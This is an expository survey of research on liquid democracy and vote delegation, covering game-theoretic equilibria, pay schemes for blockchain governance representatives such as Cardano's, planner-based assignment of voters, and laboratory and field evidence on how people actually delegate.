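Ideally, the expert would have *w* votes, rounded down because votes are indivisible. She already has one vote, so the number of people who should delegate to her is one less than that. Group size matters only because nobody else needs to delegate once she has a majority. With *r* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.6, *w* is 2.09, so exactly one person should delegate, whether the group has nine or 9,000 members.

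The other equilibria can be much worse. The table shows what happens in a group of nine with these accuracies.

| Delegations | Group is right | Equilibrium if delegation is allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | no |
| One member delegates to the expert | 75.9% | yes |
| Two delegate to the expert, and the other six form pairs in which one votes for both | 72.0% | yes |
| Everyone delegates to the expert | 70.0% | yes |
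| Everyone, including the expert, delegates to one of the other members | 60.0% | yes |

In the third row, two members have given the expert too much weight, so the members in pairs have a reason to combine their votes as well. This restores the balance but wastes the judgements of three more people. In the last row, no one person can change the result, so nobody gains by leaving. Adding members wouldn't help either, because the decision would still rest on one person with an accuracy of 0.6.

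Delegation can make coordination easier if one person knows far more than the others. The paper gives an example with three partisans for option A, one partisan for option B, one truth-seeker who knows the correct answer and four who don't. Without delegation, the four can ensure a correct result if two of them vote for B and the other two abstain. The vote is then tied at three each without the informed voter, so she decides. But the four must agree on who votes and who abstains. With delegation, all four can give their votes to her. Delegating to her can never make the result worse, whatever the others do, so none of them has to guess what the rest will choose. The argument also works if the best-informed truth-seeker is sometimes wrong, as long as her information outweighs that of all the other truth-seekers combined.

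Voters can gain from delegating even when they don't know who is informed. In another example, voter 1 is a partisan, equally likely to support either option. Voters 2 and 3 may each be informed, uninformed or partisan, and each delegates to the other if uninformed. If only voter 3 is informed, the correct option wins 75 per cent of the time without delegation, because voter 1 opposes it half of the time and voter 2's uninformed vote then decides. With delegation, voter 3 has two of the three votes, so the correct option always wins. If voter 3 is a partisan instead, voter 2's delegation does no harm on average, because the correct option would have won only half of the time without it.

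### Delegating one at a time

The bad equilibria arise because people choose without seeing what others have done. In *On the Limited Applicability of Liquid Democracy* (2021), Armstrong and Larson let voters delegate in sequence, each seeing the delegations made so far. Voting is costly, and voters all want the correct option to win, know how accurate the others are, and can delegate to anyone. The process ends when nobody can make a correct decision more likely by delegating. The resulting equilibrium is at least as accurate as having everyone vote directly.

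In the group of nine, the first member to delegate to the expert raises the group's accuracy from 75.7 to 75.9 per cent. A second delegation would lower it to 74.1 per cent, so no one else delegates. The members don't need to agree in advance on who will delegate.

To see that a second delegation would do harm, and so benefit from this protection, a member must know everyone's accuracy and all existing delegations. The gains are also small. Armstrong and Larson tested delegation on machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort data into categories and can vote on the answer. Even the best possible delegations did not significantly improve accuracy in small groups, and delegation methods that a computer can calculate quickly did not significantly improve it in groups of realistic size. *Liquid Democracy for Low-Cost Ensemble Pruning* (Armstrong and Larson, 2024) later used delegation mainly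 to find and remove redundant classifiers, so that training a group of them takes less computation.

### Opponents who always vote

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider (2022), in *Risky Vote Delegation*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They have in mind blockchains, shared digital ledgers whose users vote on changes to the software. Turnout in these votes is often very low, and they cite an average of 4.5 per cent for upgrades to Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. Delegation is supposed to solve this problem.

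In their model, all "well-behaving" voters want the good option to win, but voting costs each of them *c*. Another *f* "misbehaving" voters always vote for the bad option and bear no cost. The well-behaving voters know *f* but not who the misbehaving voters are, so each delegated vote goes to a random person among those who vote. The number of well-behaving voters is random, with mean *n*, and all of them delegate with the same probability. The model leaves out differences in how well informed they are.

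Gersbach and colleagues prove that if *f* and *n* are large enough, every well-behaving voter delegates and the bad option wins for certain. Suppose many people delegate. Their votes go to the two sides roughly in proportion to the number of direct voters on each. If one side clearly outnumbers the other, it wins whether or not one more well-behaving voter votes directly. That voter's choice matters only when the two sides are almost equal, which in a large group is too unlikely to justify the cost of voting. All the well-behaving voters therefore delegate, and the misbehaving voters receive all their votes.

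If well-behaving voters can abstain but not delegate, a vote matters only if it breaks or creates a tie. Each of these events has a probability of at most about 1/√(2π*f*), and in each the vote raises the chance of winning by one half, so the expected gain from voting is at most about 1/√(2π*f*). People therefore stop voting when *f* exceeds about 1/(2π*c*²), or 8 for a cost of 0.14. They stop earlier if they can delegate. The next table gives the probability that the good option wins when *c* is 0.14 and *n* is 30. Where there are two equilibria in which people randomise, it shows both.

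| Misbehaving voters | Delegation allowed | Abstention allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.76 or 0.08 | 0.74 or 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.71 or 0.10 | 0.74 or 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.63 or 0.14 | 0.66 or 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.57 or 0.21 | 0.63 or 0.13 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.61 or 0.19 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.55 or 0.24 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.45 or 0.32 |
| 9 or more | 0 | 0 |

With one or two misbehaving voters, delegation is slightly better, because most delegated votes go to the right side. With six, delegation turns the well-behaving voters' likely victory into certain defeat, although they outnumber their opponents by about five to one. A group that doesn't know how many opponents it has would therefore take a large risk for a small gain by allowing delegation.

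### Why the verdicts differ

| | Cost of voting | Timing | What voters know | Who receives a delegated vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mooers and colleagues (theorem) | none | all at once | their own accuracy and who the experts are | a random expert |
| *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* | none | all at once | everyone's accuracy and loyalty, or only their own | anyone the voter names |
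| Armstrong and Larson (2021) | yes | in sequence | everyone's accuracy and all earlier delegations | anyone the voter names |
| Gersbach and colleagues | yes, except for misbehaving voters | all at once | the number of opponents but not their identity | a random direct voter |

The favourable results for when voting is free concern the best equilibrium. They show what a group could achieve if it coordinated well, but a group that doesn't could still do very badly. Armstrong and Larson get a good result without prior agreement, but only because voters can observe one another and know everything relevant.

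McLennan's argument relies on voters having the same payoff, so it also no longer applies when each voter bears a private cost. What is best for the group then need not be an equilibrium. When studying costs 0.10 in the example with Petra, the combined payoff is 2.152 if Amir and Bea both study and 2.100 if neither does. Yet neither studies, because each would pay 0.10 for an improvement worth at most 0.042 to them.

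The two models also treat partisans differently. In *Information aggregation with delegation of votes*, a partisan supports the same option whatever the truth is, so she is sometimes right, and truth-seekers can cancel out her vote. The misbehaving voters of Gersbach and colleagues always vote for the wrong option, so every vote delegated to them does harm.

The worst result of Gersbach and colleagues depends most on the assumption that voters cannot tell whom to trust. Suppose that 30 well-behaving voters face 20 misbehaving ones and that voting costs 0.14. If the 30 all knew that a particular person was on their side, they could delegate to her, and she would win by 30 votes to 20. She would pay the 0.14 because they would lose without her vote. Members of a housing cooperative can probably find such a person, but blockchain users may not be able to, since they are mostly strangers to one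 another.

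## Paying representatives and assigning the work

In the delegation game, a direct voter makes the effort for everyone who relies on her, and they give her nothing in return. A small payment might correct this. In the example where 99 experts all follow a poor judge, a payment worth slightly more than 0.01 would get one of them to vote. A group could offer such a payment or tell somebody to vote.

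### Pay in proportion to delegations

It is hard to pay representatives for careful work because nobody can see how carefully they have studied an issue, and even after the vote it may be impossible to tell whether the decision was right. Delegations can be counted, so Birmpas, Lazos and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Schemes and Committee Sizes in Proof of Stake Governance*, study pay that depends only on them. They had in mind Cardano, a blockchain on which holders of the currency, ada, delegate their votes to registered representatives.

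In this model, ordinary voters can only delegate, and *n* representatives compete for their votes. Each representative chooses an effort *x* between 0 and 1/2, which gives her an accuracy of 1/2 + *x*. Her share of the delegations equals her share of the representatives' total effort. She wants to maximize her earnings minus the cost of her effort, and doesn't care which option wins.

The simplest rule divides a budget *B* in proportion to delegations. If each unit of effort costs *a* and the total effort is *X*, representative *i* gets

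uᵢ = B · xᵢ / X − a · xᵢ

She raises her effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

B · (X − xᵢ) / X² = a

If everyone makes the same effort *x*, then *X* = *nx*, and the left side becomes B(n − 1)/(n²x). Solving for *x* gives the only symmetric equilibrium, provided that the result is at most 1/2:

x = B(n − 1) / (an²)

The table shows what happens when *B* is 1.2 and *a* is 1.

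| Representatives | Effort of each | Total effort | Accuracy of each | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.80 | 0.767 | 86.2% |
| 7 | 0.147 | 1.03 | 0.647 | 79.5% |
| 21 | 0.054 | 1.14 | 0.554 | 69.4% |
| 101 | 0.012 | 1.19 | 0.512 | 59.4% |
| 1,001 | 0.001 | 1.20 | 0.501 | 53.0% |

Adding representatives hardly changes the total effort, so each one makes less. The expected number of correct votes exceeds half of all votes by *nx*, which is never more than 1.2 here. With 1,001 representatives, the standard deviation of that number is about 16 votes, so the result is almost entirely due to chance. As *n* grows, the probability of a correct decision tends to 50 per cent.

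The group has enough money for a single representative to be right every time, which would cost 0.5, less than half of the budget. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, show that changing the formula would not help a large committee whose members all make the same effort. Nobody works at a loss, so under any rule with a fixed budget, total effort can't exceed *B*/*a*. As the committee grows, it loses any advantage over choosing the option that initially seemed more likely to be right.

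### Paying only a few

Birmpas and colleagues propose paying *B*/*k* to each representative who holds at least 1/*k* of the delegations, and nothing to anyone else. If *B* is 1.2 and *k* is 3, a representative needs at least a third of the delegations to earn 0.4.

In any pure equilibrium, exactly *k* representatives work. If more than *k* did, they could not all hold 1/*k* of the delegations, and those who fell short would stop working. If fewer than *k* did, the one who worked hardest would hold more than 1/*k* and could work slightly less without losing her pay. The *k* who work therefore each hold exactly 1/*k* of the delegations and make the same effort.

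Competition from outside keeps that effort up. If three representatives each make an effort of *x*, an outsider who makes an effort of 1.5*x* would attract a third of the delegations. This would be profitable if 1.5*x* cost less than 0.4, so *x* must be at least 0.267. It can't exceed 0.4, because the three would then be working at a loss. Their majority is therefore right between 86.2 and 97.2 per cent of the time, even with 998 others waiting to replace them. The lower figure is the same as under proportional pay with three representatives, so the guaranteed improvement comes entirely from limiting their number.

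The rule leaves some money unspent if fewer than *k* people qualify. If it instead divided the whole budget among those who did, one of the three could work very slightly harder, push the other two just below a third and take all 1.2. Birmpas and colleagues prove that this version has no pure equilibrium. Their own rule is also fragile, because each representative holds exactly the share she needs. If one voter moved his delegation for an unrelated reason, a representative could lose her entire pay.

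If cost rises in proportion to effort, a group does best to pay only one representative. A total effort of 0.3 gives one representative an accuracy of 80 per cent, but gives three who contribute 0.1 each a combined accuracy of only 64.8 per cent. However, the threshold rule does not work when *k* is 1, because a sole representative holds all the delegations at any positive effort and can therefore always work less. When *k* is 2, the representatives have equal weight and a coin toss settles their disagreements, so together they are only as accurate as either alone.

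Larger committees can be better if cost rises steeply with effort. When the cost is *x*⁴ and the budget is 0.01, three representatives are right 83.3 per cent of the time and one is right 81.6 per cent. With a budget of 0.04, one is again better, at 94.7 per cent against 93.1 per cent for three. Birmpas and colleagues also consider a learning curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off, and report that three representatives are better than one when the budget exceeds about 4.35. This appears to be a mistake, because at that budget their formulas give an accuracy of 98.7 per cent for one representative and 88.9 per cent for three.

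### Effort or popularity

All these results assume that voters delegate in proportion to representatives' effort. Birmpas and colleagues suggest that better-informed representatives attract more voters, or that voters follow those with a good long-term record. But they also say that representatives have to work at advertising their opinions, which doesn't make a ballot more accurate.

If only half of the delegations depend on effort and the three representatives split the other half equally, extra effort earns half as much under proportional pay. Each representative then makes half the effort, and majority accuracy falls from 86.2 to 69.5 per cent. If delegations depended only on fame, proportional pay would produce no effort.

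Cardano does not pay its representatives directly. In *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, Talmon and Elem (2026) think this may deter good candidates who cannot afford to work unpaid, and leave the work to people with another reason to do it, such as employees of interested companies and large holders of the currency. Voters can switch representatives for no more than the ordinary network fee. This should make representatives responsive, but Talmon and Elem warn that it may favour popularity over principle. The ten largest representatives hold nearly half of the active voting power, so paying representatives in proportion to their voting power would give those ten nearly half of the money.

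In August 2026, a group of Cardano users asked the blockchain's treasury for 4.2 million ada to study the question for a year and run a trial with real payments. Their proposal, published on CardanoCube, includes checking whether the assumptions of Birmpas and colleagues hold on Cardano. They warn that badly designed pay could reward superficial activity and strengthen those who already have the most votes. They also report that one of the groups on the committee that checks proposals against Cardano's constitution retired because it was not paid.

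Even a representative who has studied the issue may not use what she learned. Beccuti and Schneider point out that if her pay depends only on delegations, she earns the same whichever way she votes. A small bribe could then decide her vote. This worry is realistic, since *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) reports that delegated votes on another blockchain network, Arbitrum, are openly sold proposal by proposal.

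Beccuti and Schneider propose dividing the budget among the representatives on the winning side, but only if that side includes a majority of the representatives. A representative then has a reason to vote for the option she believes is right, because well-informed colleagues will probably vote for it too. With three representatives and a budget of 1.2, this rule can raise each representative's effort from 0.267 to 0.317 and majority accuracy from 86.2 to 91.2 per cent.

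This rule also allows the less accurate equilibrium, which the representatives would prefer because each would keep 0.133 after costs instead of 0.083. There are also equilibria in which they all vote the same way whatever they have learned, since a lone dissenter earns nothing. Because Cardano publishes votes while voting is still open, a representative could wait and copy the majority. Beccuti and Schneider suggest keeping ballots secret until the deadline.

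False identities are a problem for both schemes. Under the threshold rule, a representative who runs two accounts can read a proposal once and collect two payments. Under Beccuti and Schneider's rule, someone with 60 per cent of the votes on a committee of three could split into three identities and control three of the five resulting members.

### A planner who picks the voters

A group could have a planner assign the work instead of offering pay and seeing who accepts. In the model of Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues, each member names the people she would accept as her proxy and has one cost for voting and another for delegating. The planner decides who votes and where everyone else's vote goes, using only accepted proxies, so that everyone is represented at the lowest total cost.

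Delegating can cost money as well as time. ENS, an organisation that runs a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, set aside funds for a three-month programme, starting in July 2026, to encourage delegation. The funding proposal by avsa.eth, *Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)*, mentions a plan to cover members' transaction fees when they change delegates.

The planner can find the cheapest solution with a simple procedure:

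1. Everyone whose cost of voting is lower than her cost of delegating votes.
2. Divide the members into strongly connected components, as in the existence proof for fixed types, and find those with no links out.
3. If such a component has no voter yet, appoint the member for whom her own voting cost plus the others' delegating costs is lowest.
4. Everyone else delegates along a path to someone who votes.

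A component with no outgoing links needs a member who votes, because its members' votes cannot leave it. One is enough, since everyone in the component can reach her. Members of other components can always reach a voter by following links.

Suppose the five members of the sports club face a new decision. As before, Rosa, Sam and Tess accept one another, Tess also accepts Uma, and Uma and Vic accept each other.

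| Member | Hours to vote | Hours to delegate | What the planner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 4 | 1 | delegates |
| Sam | 2 | 3 | votes |
| Tess | 5 | 1 | delegates |
| Uma | 5 | 1 | delegates |
| Vic | 6 | 3 | votes |

Sam votes because voting takes him less time than delegating. Uma and Vic form the only component with no links out. Together they would spend seven hours if Vic voted and eight if Uma did, so the planner appoints Vic, although voting takes him longer than it takes anyone else. The club spends 11 hours, compared with 22 if everyone voted.

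Arrangements that take the same total time can give different voters the most power. If Rosa and Tess both delegate to Sam, he has three of the five votes. If Tess delegates to Uma instead, her vote passes to Vic, who then has three. Both arrangements take 11 hours, so when Sam and Vic disagree, the planner's choice of arrangement in effect decides who wins.

The club could limit everyone to two votes, but it would then need a third voter. The cheapest choice is Rosa, who raises the total to 14 hours. In a large group, such extra demands can make the planner's problem NP-complete:

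| Extra demand | How hard the problem becomes |
|---|---|
| No chain longer than a fixed limit of two or more steps | NP-complete, but easy if each member names at most one proxy |
| Nobody casts more than a fixed limit of four or more votes | NP-complete, but easy if each member names at most one proxy |
| Up to a given number of members may go unrepresented | NP-complete, but easy if that number is a small constant |

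These problems are hard because the choices interact. The proof for short chains uses many pairs of members, and the budget allows only one member of each pair to vote. Each choice shortens some members' chains and lengthens others', and finding a combination that suits everyone is as hard as solving a logic puzzle. This isn't a concern for a small club, because 20 members can form only about a million possible groups of voters, and a computer can check the chains for all of them.

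### A duty to vote

The planner needs to know how long voting and delegating would take each member, and members may have a reason to lie. If Vic claims that voting would take him eight hours, the planner appoints Uma instead. Vic then spends three hours delegating rather than six hours voting, and the club's total rises to 12 hours.

Pay could solve this problem. Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues note that the costs in their model could stand for the payments people would need to take part. Uma and Vic could each state how much they would want for voting instead of delegating. The one who asked for less would vote and receive what the other had asked for. If both answered honestly, Uma would ask for four hours' pay and Vic for three, so Vic would vote and receive four hours' pay. As long as the two care only about time and money, neither gains by lying, because each person's answer affects whether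 they vote but not how much they receive.

Neither the planner nor this auction takes accuracy into account. With the accuracies from the earlier example, Rosa is the best judge in the club, yet the planner may have her delegate to Sam, who is much worse. Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues aim to give each voter a representative she accepts, while Birmpas and colleagues aim for a correct decision. Even the first aim depends on trust carrying over from one delegation to the next, which may fail when interests are correlated.

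An outsider could also manipulate the procedure by changing who takes part. If someone had Sam excluded from the club's vote, Vic would cast all four remaining votes. Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues prove that finding the right people to add or remove is NP-hard in general, but easy when each member names at most one proxy. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it gives little protection to a club of five, where anyone can see what would happen without Sam.

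Many countries oblige citizens to take part in decisions by serving on juries. Courts usually choose jurors at random, though, while the planner would appoint Vic every time the costs were the same. Members might accept the duty more readily if they took turns, but the club would spend an extra hour whenever Uma voted in Vic's place.

A planner can make Vic vote but can't make him study the issue first. Under the delegation game's payoffs, he would study anyway, because he prefers an informed ballot to a coin toss even after subtracting the effort. But if he cares only about the result and expects Sam's three votes to decide it, he has no reason to study, and he may skip nearly all of the six hours the planner counted on.

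## What people do when they can delegate

In theory, voters who care only about which option wins should often keep votes that they would delegate in the delegation game. Mooers and colleagues paid people when their group decided correctly, but many behaved as if they were playing the delegation game.

### A prize in one of two boxes

In the first experiment, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box. Each participant received a message naming one colour and the probability that the message was right. This probability was 70 per cent for experts. For everyone else it was a random number between 50 and 70 per cent, which only the recipient knew. Experts had to vote. The others could either vote or delegate to an expert, and if there were several experts, the computer picked one at random. In other rounds, non-experts could abstain but not delegate.

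Mooers and colleagues ran two series of sessions, each with 150 people. Groups had either five members, including one expert, or 15 members, including three experts. The first series took place over Zoom in 2021, mostly with students, who played 20 rounds under each of two conditions. In the second, participants played 40 rounds under a single condition and also reported how they would vote if everyone had to. After each round, participants learned where the prize was and how many people had delegated or abstained.

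The table shows how often a group would find the prize if its members followed their messages whenever they voted.

| | Five members | Fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best equilibrium with delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Best equilibrium with abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| All non-experts delegate | 70.0% | 76.7% |

In the best equilibrium with delegation, non-experts delegate only when their message is barely better than a coin toss. In the small groups, they delegate if it is less than 54.3 per cent reliable, which happens 22 per cent of the time. In the large groups, the cutoff is 53.2 per cent, and they delegate 16 per cent of the time. In the best equilibrium with abstention, they abstain about 40 per cent of the time.

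Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as in that equilibrium. The paper's regressions imply that non-experts delegated a little over half the time in the first series and roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the time in the second. They abstained 35 to 50 per cent of the time, close to the prediction.

In a group of five, the expert decides alone if at least two of the other four delegate to her. At the equilibrium rate, this happens in about one group in five. It happens in 69 per cent of groups if people delegate half the time, and in 97 per cent if they delegate 80 per cent of the time.

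Delegating too often does little harm in a group of five. Suppose all four non-experts delegate whenever their messages fall below the same cutoff. If they delegate 53 per cent of the time, the group finds the prize 71.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as if everyone voted. If they delegate 80 per cent of the time, it finds the prize 70.2 per cent of the time. Too much delegation therefore wastes the possible gain of 1.4 percentage points and adds a loss of about the same size at most. It could do more harm in the larger groups.

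### Did the groups decide worse?

With one exception, groups that could delegate found the prize slightly less often than they would have if everyone had voted. None of these differences was statistically significant. Delegation and universal voting led to the same decision more than 70 per cent of the time, which left few decisions on which to compare them.

Mooers and colleagues therefore simulated the experiment 100,000 times by drawing participants at random from their data to form new groups. They compared delegation with voting by all only on decisions where the two led to different results. Averaged over the two series, voting by all did better in 70 per cent of the simulated experiments with groups of five and in 67 per cent of those with groups of 15. In the same comparison with abstention, voting by all did better in only 44 per cent with groups of five and 31 per cent with groups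 of 15.

Their introduction overstates the result for delegation when it says that voting by all was correct more than two thirds of the time when the methods disagreed. Two thirds is roughly the share of simulated experiments in which voting by all did better, often by a narrow margin. In groups of five, the most likely result was that voting by all was right in 54 per cent of the disagreements and delegation in 46 per cent. The methods disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, so voting by all was right about 2 percentage points more often overall.

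Simulating more experiments adds no information about how people behave. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 4,900 independent decisions, and in each series Mooers and colleagues had only 240 for each condition with groups of five. For small groups, voting by all beat delegation in 85 per cent of the simulations based on the first series, but in only 55 per cent of those based on the second. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people delegate more than they should, but weak evidence that groups decide worse as a result.

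### Moving dots

People outside a laboratory rarely know that they have a 58 per cent chance of being right and an expert has 70 per cent. Seeing both numbers might also encourage people to delegate. In their second experiment, Mooers and colleagues replaced the messages with a test of perception.

In this experiment, 550 people recruited online watched 300 moving dots for one second at a time. A few of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. Fifteen dots (5 per cent) moved together for participants in groups of five or 15, and nine (3 per cent) for those in groups of 125. Participants first reported which direction they had seen. They then chose whether to cast that answer as a vote or, depending on the condition, to delegate or abstain. The experts were the fifth of the participants who had done best in the previous 40 trials. Each participant completed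 120 trials and earned money for their own correct answers as well as for the group's.

People again delegated about half of the time. Delegation was more than twice as common as abstention in groups of five and 60 per cent more common in groups of 15. Having everyone vote did better than delegation in 87 per cent of the simulated experiments with groups of five, 97 per cent of those with groups of 15 and 95 per cent of those with groups of 125. The evidence that delegation does harm is therefore stronger than in the first experiment, although the figure for groups of 125 comes from only one group for each voting method.

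There was less to gain from delegating here because the experts were not much more accurate than the others. In the two smaller group sizes, experts were right 63 per cent of the time and non-experts 58 per cent. People with a good recent score had often just been lucky, and they did less well afterwards. Participants did not allow for this and believed that the experts were right 71 per cent of the time, although they estimated their own accuracy almost perfectly, at 58 per cent on average.

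Overestimating the experts explains only some of the delegation. The formula for the ideal number of votes implies that an expert who is right 63 per cent of the time is worth about 1.6 people who are right 58 per cent of the time, so nobody should delegate to her. If the experts had been as good as participants believed, each would have been worth 2.8 ordinary voters. One of the four non-experts in a group of five should then have delegated, but about half of the non-experts did.

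### Why people delegated so much

Mooers and colleagues consider several explanations for why people delegated far more than predicted. One is that people may feel that abstaining is cowardly, while delegating to someone better informed is responsible. This could explain why they delegated more than they abstained, but it does not explain the excess delegation, because abstention was close to the predicted level.

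Another possibility is that participants distrusted the other non-experts and wanted to give the experts more weight against them. However, participants in the first experiment learned after every round how many others had delegated. If they had been worried about too many badly informed votes, this information should have reassured them and made them delegate less, but it hardly affected their choices.

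The explanation that Mooers and colleagues prefer is that people overlook the cost of concentrating votes. They suggest two ways in which this might happen:

- *Correlation neglect.* A voter does not fully realise that when several people delegate to one expert, their votes will all be right or wrong together.
- *Equilibrium neglect.* A voter compares herself with the expert and forgets about everyone else. Someone who is asked whether she wants to abstain is more likely to wonder who will vote in her place.

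The choices of people with good messages fit the second idea. When messages were at least 65 per cent reliable, non-experts in groups of five delegated 37 per cent of the time but abstained only 9 per cent. In groups of 15, the figures were 27 and 13 per cent. In the second series, even people with messages this reliable delegated about 60 per cent of the time in groups of five. If only the expert and the voter were involved, delegating would be right for any voter whose message was less than 70 per cent reliable.

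A voter who makes this comparison behaves much like a voter in the delegation game. If everyone in the first experiment had behaved this way, nearly all non-experts would have delegated. The actual delegation rates lie between that prediction and the best equilibrium for people who care about the result. The payoffs of Bloembergen and colleagues may therefore describe the way many people think about delegating, even when those people are paid for something else.

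But few participants followed the rule consistently. In groups of five, only three of 60 people in the first series and four of 30 in the second delegated at every opportunity. As both theories of voters who care about the result suggest, most delegated when their message was poor and voted when it was good, but they set their cutoff too high.

### Delegates whom people know

In both of these experiments, the organisers told participants who the experts were, whereas in ordinary life people have to find out for themselves. In *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025) studied how people choose delegates when they know the other members of their group. Their six experiments had 168 participants, who produced 62 delegation graphs and more than 11,000 votes. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and could delegate to another member of their group.

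Their results were more encouraging. People tended to delegate to others more competent than themselves, and votes did not become too concentrated. These are the main conditions under which delegation does no harm in the theory of Halpern and colleagues. But Mooers and colleagues point out that groups did not answer significantly more questions correctly with delegation than when everyone voted.

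| | Mooers and colleagues | Berinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive votes | people labelled as experts | anyone in the group |
| What voters know about delegates | their status, and in the first experiment their exact accuracy | what they have learned from knowing them |
| The task | a hidden prize or moving dots | general-knowledge questions |
| Main comparison | the best equilibrium, or voting by all | the conditions in a theory of large groups |

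The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in Mooers and colleagues' experiments also delegated to people who were better informed, and were more likely to do so when the difference was greater. Their mistake was in how often they delegated. Berinsky and colleagues had no equilibrium to compare their participants with, so their finding that delegations went to competent people does not show whether participants delegated too often.

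Letting people choose their delegates freely may also spread votes more widely. When everybody in a group sees the same person labelled as an expert, they all delegate to her. If they rely on their own impressions, one may choose a friend who reads a lot of history and another a colleague who is good at quizzes. These impressions will be less accurate than an official label, but the mistakes may keep any one delegate from deciding the outcome alone.

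The 11,000 votes came from only six experiments, with an average of 28 participants who each answered many questions. The many individual choices provide fairly good evidence of whether people chose competent delegates. But the researchers could observe the concentration of votes only once in each of the 62 graphs, and the same people appear in several of them. Groups of this size also cannot show whether the largest share of votes would keep shrinking in an electorate of thousands, as the theory requires.

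### Powerful delegates in the Pirate Party

The German Pirate Party used LiquidFeedback on a much larger scale. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling and colleagues (2015) analysed daily copies of the party's records from 2010 to 2013 to look for "super-voters", people with so many delegations that they could sway decisions.

Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018) summarise the results in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*. Super-voters had considerable power but did not use all of it to change the outcome of votes, and they often supported proposals that most other voters supported too. Gölz and colleagues accept that the super-voters seem to have behaved responsibly, but still think it would be better to distribute power more evenly. A party that depends on super-voters' restraint has no protection if they change their minds or others replace them.

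Voting with the majority is also weak evidence of restraint. A super-voter may agree with most of the party and so have no reason to use her power against it. Her own votes may also help create the majority. Suppose she casts 200 of 1,001 votes and each of the other voters is equally likely to vote either way. Her side would almost always win, even if she ignored what everyone else wanted. To see how she uses her power, we need to know what happens when most of the others disagree with her.

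We also can't determine from the records why members delegated. One member might have delegated to avoid reading a proposal, while another might have read everything and delegated only in case she was away. The records show who voted, but not who had read the proposal.

Google tried liquid democracy among its employees from 2012 to 2015. Employees used it to choose things such as food and logos for charity events, according to *Delegation under Liquid Democracy* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022). The trial tested whether people could use such a system at work. It is less useful as a test of whether delegation saves effort, because employees can form an opinion about food without studying the question first.

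### Blockchain organisations

Much more is at stake in some blockchain organisations, several of which control billions of dollars. Their members vote on how to spend shared funds and change the software, usually with one vote for each digital token they hold. *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) studies 18 of these organisations. According to Hall's summary, the data cover more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals between 2021 and 2023.

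On average, members had delegated only 17 per cent of the voting power, and delegates voted about a third of the time, according to a 2025 summary of Hall's research by PolicyEd, an educational website. In the talk *Liquid democracy in the wild*, Hall argues that the main obstacle to liquid democracy in practice is low participation, whereas the worry in theory is too much delegation.

Delegation is lower in these figures than in the experiments, where people delegated at least half of the time. The experiments required participants to make a choice in every round, while a token holder can ignore a proposal altogether. A token holder who wants to delegate also has to find a delegate, which may take longer than the few seconds that participants needed to press a button. Low delegation on a platform therefore does not mean that people prefer to vote themselves, since many neither vote nor delegate.

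Votes can also become concentrated when few people delegate. Suppose that members delegate 17 per cent of the voting power and that each delegated vote has a one-in-three chance of being cast. Delegates then cast about 6 per cent of all possible votes. If the owners of the other 83 per cent vote on one proposal in 20, they cast about 4 per cent, so delegates cast nearly 60 per cent of the votes that are actually cast. On Cardano, a few large representatives hold much of the active voting power.

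Hall and Miyazaki also found that people with fewer tokens were more likely to delegate. We would expect this if effort matters, because a proposal takes as long to read for someone with ten tokens as for someone with a million, but the smaller holder has less to gain from a good decision. Small holders might also delegate because they think their few votes will make no difference. The data are consistent with both reasons.

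More active voters received more delegations. Hall and Miyazaki take this as a sign that people make somewhat informed choices. This is plausible, but some delegates may have become more active because others were relying on them. That cannot happen in the delegation game.

The best evidence about costs comes from online hubs where members can compare possible delegates. Hall and Miyazaki compared changes in participation over the same period between organisations that opened a hub and those that did not. They estimate that the hubs significantly increased delegation and the overall rate of voting. Because a hub makes it easier to find a delegate, this result supports Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues' argument that delegating has a cost of its own. It does not show how people respond when voting directly becomes harder or easier.

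### What did voting cost?

An experiment that tests the delegation game would have to vary the cost of voting directly or becoming informed, and let each person choose whether to delegate. No such experiment appears to exist. Mooers and colleagues report knowing of none that combines costly information with delegation.

| Study | Did people pay to vote? | Did they pay for information? | Could each person delegate? |
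|---|---|---|---|
| Mooers and colleagues, hidden prize | no | no | yes |
| Mooers and colleagues, moving dots | no | no | yes |
| Berinsky and colleagues | no | no | yes |
| Kling and colleagues | effort not measured | effort not measured | yes |
| Hall and Miyazaki | effort not measured | effort not measured | yes |
| Mechtenberg and Tyran | no | yes | no |

In Mooers and colleagues' first experiment, everyone received a free message before choosing what to do. In the second, people had already watched the dots and given an answer before deciding whether to delegate. Delegating saved them almost no effort in either experiment, so a wish to avoid effort cannot explain why they did it so often. If they had needed to work for their information, even more might have delegated.

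Mechtenberg and Tyran (2018), in *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice*, charged people for information, but only the group as a whole could delegate. Groups of seven chose between two companies for a building project, and each member earned 25 euros if the group chose the right one. The group could either vote or leave the decision to a "mayor", who was right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. Before a vote, members could pay 0.10, 0.90 or 1.70 euros for a hint that was right 60 per cent of the time. They could then vote or abstain for free.

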